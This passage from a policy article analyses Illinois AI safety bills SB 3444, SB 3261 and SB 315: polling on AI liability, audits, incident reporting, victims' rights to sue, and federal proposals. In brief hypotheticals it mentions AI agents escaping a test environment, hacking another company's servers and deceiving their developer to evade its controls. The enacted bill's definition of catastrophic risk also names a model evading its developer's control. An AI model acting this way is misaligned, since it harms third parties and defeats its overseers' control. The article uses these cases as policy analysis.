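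By May, OpenAI had little to lose by giving up the liability shield, because Cunningham had already said that the final bill was unlikely to include sweeping relief, and the governor had objected to it. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is better evidence of a real change, because that bill included penalties and required outside audits. Transformer believed this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed such audits in a state bill. It suggested that the company might have come to take the stakes more seriously, or that its public affairs chief, Chris Lehane, might be "simply reading the room". A spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process.

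SB 3444 then missed its last deadline. On May 22, it went back under a Senate rule to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. The Illinois General Assembly's log records no vote on the bill. Most bills that go back to Assignments stay there, but SB 315 went back under the same rule in April 2025, and senators revived it 13 months later. Senators could in theory revive SB 3444 until the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

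### What the polls measured

The main coverage of the bill included only one figure on local opinion, from a Secure AI Project poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Scott Wisor cited the poll in a remark to Wired, which Miller reproduces, but the remark did not include the exact question, the number of people polled or the dates. The question's wording matters because small changes to it can shift the result a lot.

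Demand Progress, another advocacy group, did publish the questions from its national poll. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 2,000 adults chose between two statements online in September 2025. Fifty-nine percent chose the statement that people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers, or the businesses deploying the AI, liable for damages. Twenty percent chose the statement that Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, and 21 percent were unsure.

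About 75 percent of people who chose a side favored liability. That is a large majority but well short of 90 percent, even though the wording favored liability. The statement supporting protection, which a fifth of respondents chose, gave helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon as its example of unintended harm.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not cover liability, but it is more reliable on general attitudes because the university center recruited its panel by random sampling. In June and July 2026, 68 percent of its 1,320 respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 58 percent of the Republicans among them. Only 8 percent said it had done too much. The center's February and March survey gives some support to OpenAI's argument for national rules, since 52 percent wanted the federal government to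 take the lead and only 15 percent wanted the states to.

Wisor's figure is probably right about the direction of public opinion, and an advocacy group's poll can show a legislator that "no exemption for AI companies" is a popular slogan. But such a poll does not measure how many people would reject the narrower trade that SB 3444 offered.

### From SB 3261 to SB 315

Transformer describes SB 315 as a later form of SB 3261, the bill that Anthropic backed in April. SB 315 also draws heavily on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced on February 3, the same day she introduced SB 3261. SB 315's title comes from SB 3312, as do the term "frontier AI framework" for a developer's safety plan and the choice of the state's emergency management agency to receive reports. The annual audits appear to come from SB 3261.

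SB 315 was a placeholder that Senate President Don Harmon had filed in January 2025. It had already cleared a committee and a second reading, so Edly-Allen could save time by replacing its entire text. According to LegiScan, the Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Cunningham became a co-sponsor that day. Edly-Allen told Capitol News Illinois that legislation typically doesn't move this fast.

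The opponents were mostly technology groups. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* names the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and mentions other trade associations. Build American AI, an arm of a political committee backed by the same firm and OpenAI, endorsed the bill only after it had passed.

SB 315 left out the child protection plans and the reports of deaths or injuries of minors that SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required.

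Munis wrote in Fortune (2026) that SB 3261 would also make developers liable for such harm, but the introduced text has no such clause. The text defines a "child safety risk" in terms of harm to children, and would have required large chatbot providers to assess and reduce that risk. The attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 per violation from these providers, but families would have gained no new right to damages. Dropping these provisions therefore removed safety duties but did not change families' existing claims.

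SB 3261 would have banned large developers from using or releasing a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but SB 315 has no such ban. Victims of a catastrophe could have used the ban in court, because Illinois courts can treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. The commuter in the nerve-gas example could have argued that releasing a model with a weapons filter tested only in English broke the ban. The commuter would still have needed experts to explain why the risk was unreasonable, so the advantage in a damages suit might have been small. The ban would have mattered more to the attorney general, who could have sought a penalty before anyone was hurt.

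The legislature also narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. Under SB 3261, any theft of a frontier model's weights would have counted. Under SB 315, a theft or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Regulators could learn most from near misses, but developers may not have to report them. For example, if AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers, but nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agents had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

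The audit requirements became weaker in some ways and stronger in others. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, would have started the audits in January 2027 and let the attorney general see the auditor's report with only the redactions that federal law required. The enacted version starts them a year later and also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the attorney general's copy. It lacks SB 3261's instruction that auditors point out promises too vague to check, which would have discouraged developers from writing them. But it bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars developers from making the auditor's fee depend on the result.

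Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. According to the Daily Herald, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, and that the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability".

### What SB 315 requires

The Illinois General Assembly's enacted text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

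- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition determines only which dangers a developer must plan for, unlike SB 3444's definition of critical harm, so victims don't lose the right to sue if there are more than 50 casualties.

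| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 as introduced | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Published safety plan | Optional, in return for the shield | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | Every year | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
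| Victims' negligence claims | Blocked if the developer met the conditions | Not mentioned | Preserved |

SB 315 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical incidents. But the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under the act for keeping an incident secret. This gap may matter because a start-up with little revenue could train a very capable model.

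If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 72-hour deadline for reporting other critical incidents starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

From January 1, 2027, when SB 315 takes effect, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A developer that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers also begin in 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the requirements for safety frameworks and audits don't begin until January 1, 2028. Transparency reports are required a year before the frameworks, even though large developers' reports must summarize assessments made under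 those frameworks. California's law already requires large developers to have a framework, so most of them will have assessments to summarize.

Illinois is the first state to make audits compulsory. New York's legislature included them in an early version of the RAISE Act but removed them after industry opposition, according to Transformer. Latham & Watkins says the act now only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which the firm distinguishes from "an affirmative audit mandate". Describing a very limited use of outside experts could therefore satisfy New York's law but not Illinois's.

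An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards". In the earlier example of the ignored warning, an auditor could list the broken ten-day promise as a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. If the developer had instead promised to review warnings "when appropriate", the auditor might find no deviation.

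Even the $3 million penalty for a repeat violation is far less than the $20 million cost of the safeguard in the earlier example, so much of the law's effect depends on publicity and lawsuits.

### Whether victims can still sue

Section 25 gives victims no right to sue over a breach of the act itself, and any civil penalties go to a state fund.

Under Section 30, the act's duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The commuter could therefore bring the same negligence and product liability claims as before SB 315. A developer that had followed its framework perfectly could offer that to the jury as evidence of care, but it could still lose.

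SB 315 amends the Illinois Whistleblower Act to protect employees who report violations in good faith. Crowell & Moring says employees fired for such reports may be able to sue the developer under the Whistleblower Act.

The new law may help victims most by giving them information. A developer must publish its auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. If a report showed that managers had ignored several warnings about a weapons filter, victims could use it to supply the specific facts that Illinois courts expect in a complaint, and it might support a claim of recklessness.

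SB 315 exempts incident reports and unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so a victim could not get them by asking the state's emergency management agency. But the developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, and the victim's lawyers could ask for it once a judge lets a case proceed.

### Liability in the federal proposals of December 2026

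SB 315 also became part of the argument over federal law. In May, Wisor told Transformer that safety advocates would have "a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books" and that they would refuse a weak deal on preemption. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the first test of his prediction, would have overridden SB 315's audit and reporting rules.

By December, the proposals had moved closer to his position. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published that month, describes three major plans for regulating frontier AI. None would override stronger state laws, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. SB 315 may have contributed to the change, but Congress had other reasons to reconsider, including growing public concern about AI.

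The three plans differ in what they would require of developers. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a victim could not argue that a developer had breached one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Federal approval of an AI model could complicate victims' claims. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court barred the claims of a patient whose catheter had burst in his artery, because federal regulators had approved the device and a statute stopped states from adding different requirements. A developer with an approved model could make the same argument if Congress included a similar clause. A plan that leaves stronger state laws in place should not contain one, but Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating that approval does not bar negligence claims.

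The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest on liability. According to Transformer, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under the draft, the utility in the earlier example, whose equipment an AI agent wrecked, could probably recover damages from the developer.

The commuter might get less from the draft, because a model that helps an attacker make nerve gas on request has done what its user intended. But a court could find that the developer never intended its model to help, so the result may depend on whose intention the final wording refers to. The wording will also need to specify whether victims must prove carelessness, and whether a developer can pass the liability on to its customers by contract.

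None of the three plans was law in early December, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would start around the end of 2028, after the first year of Illinois's audits.
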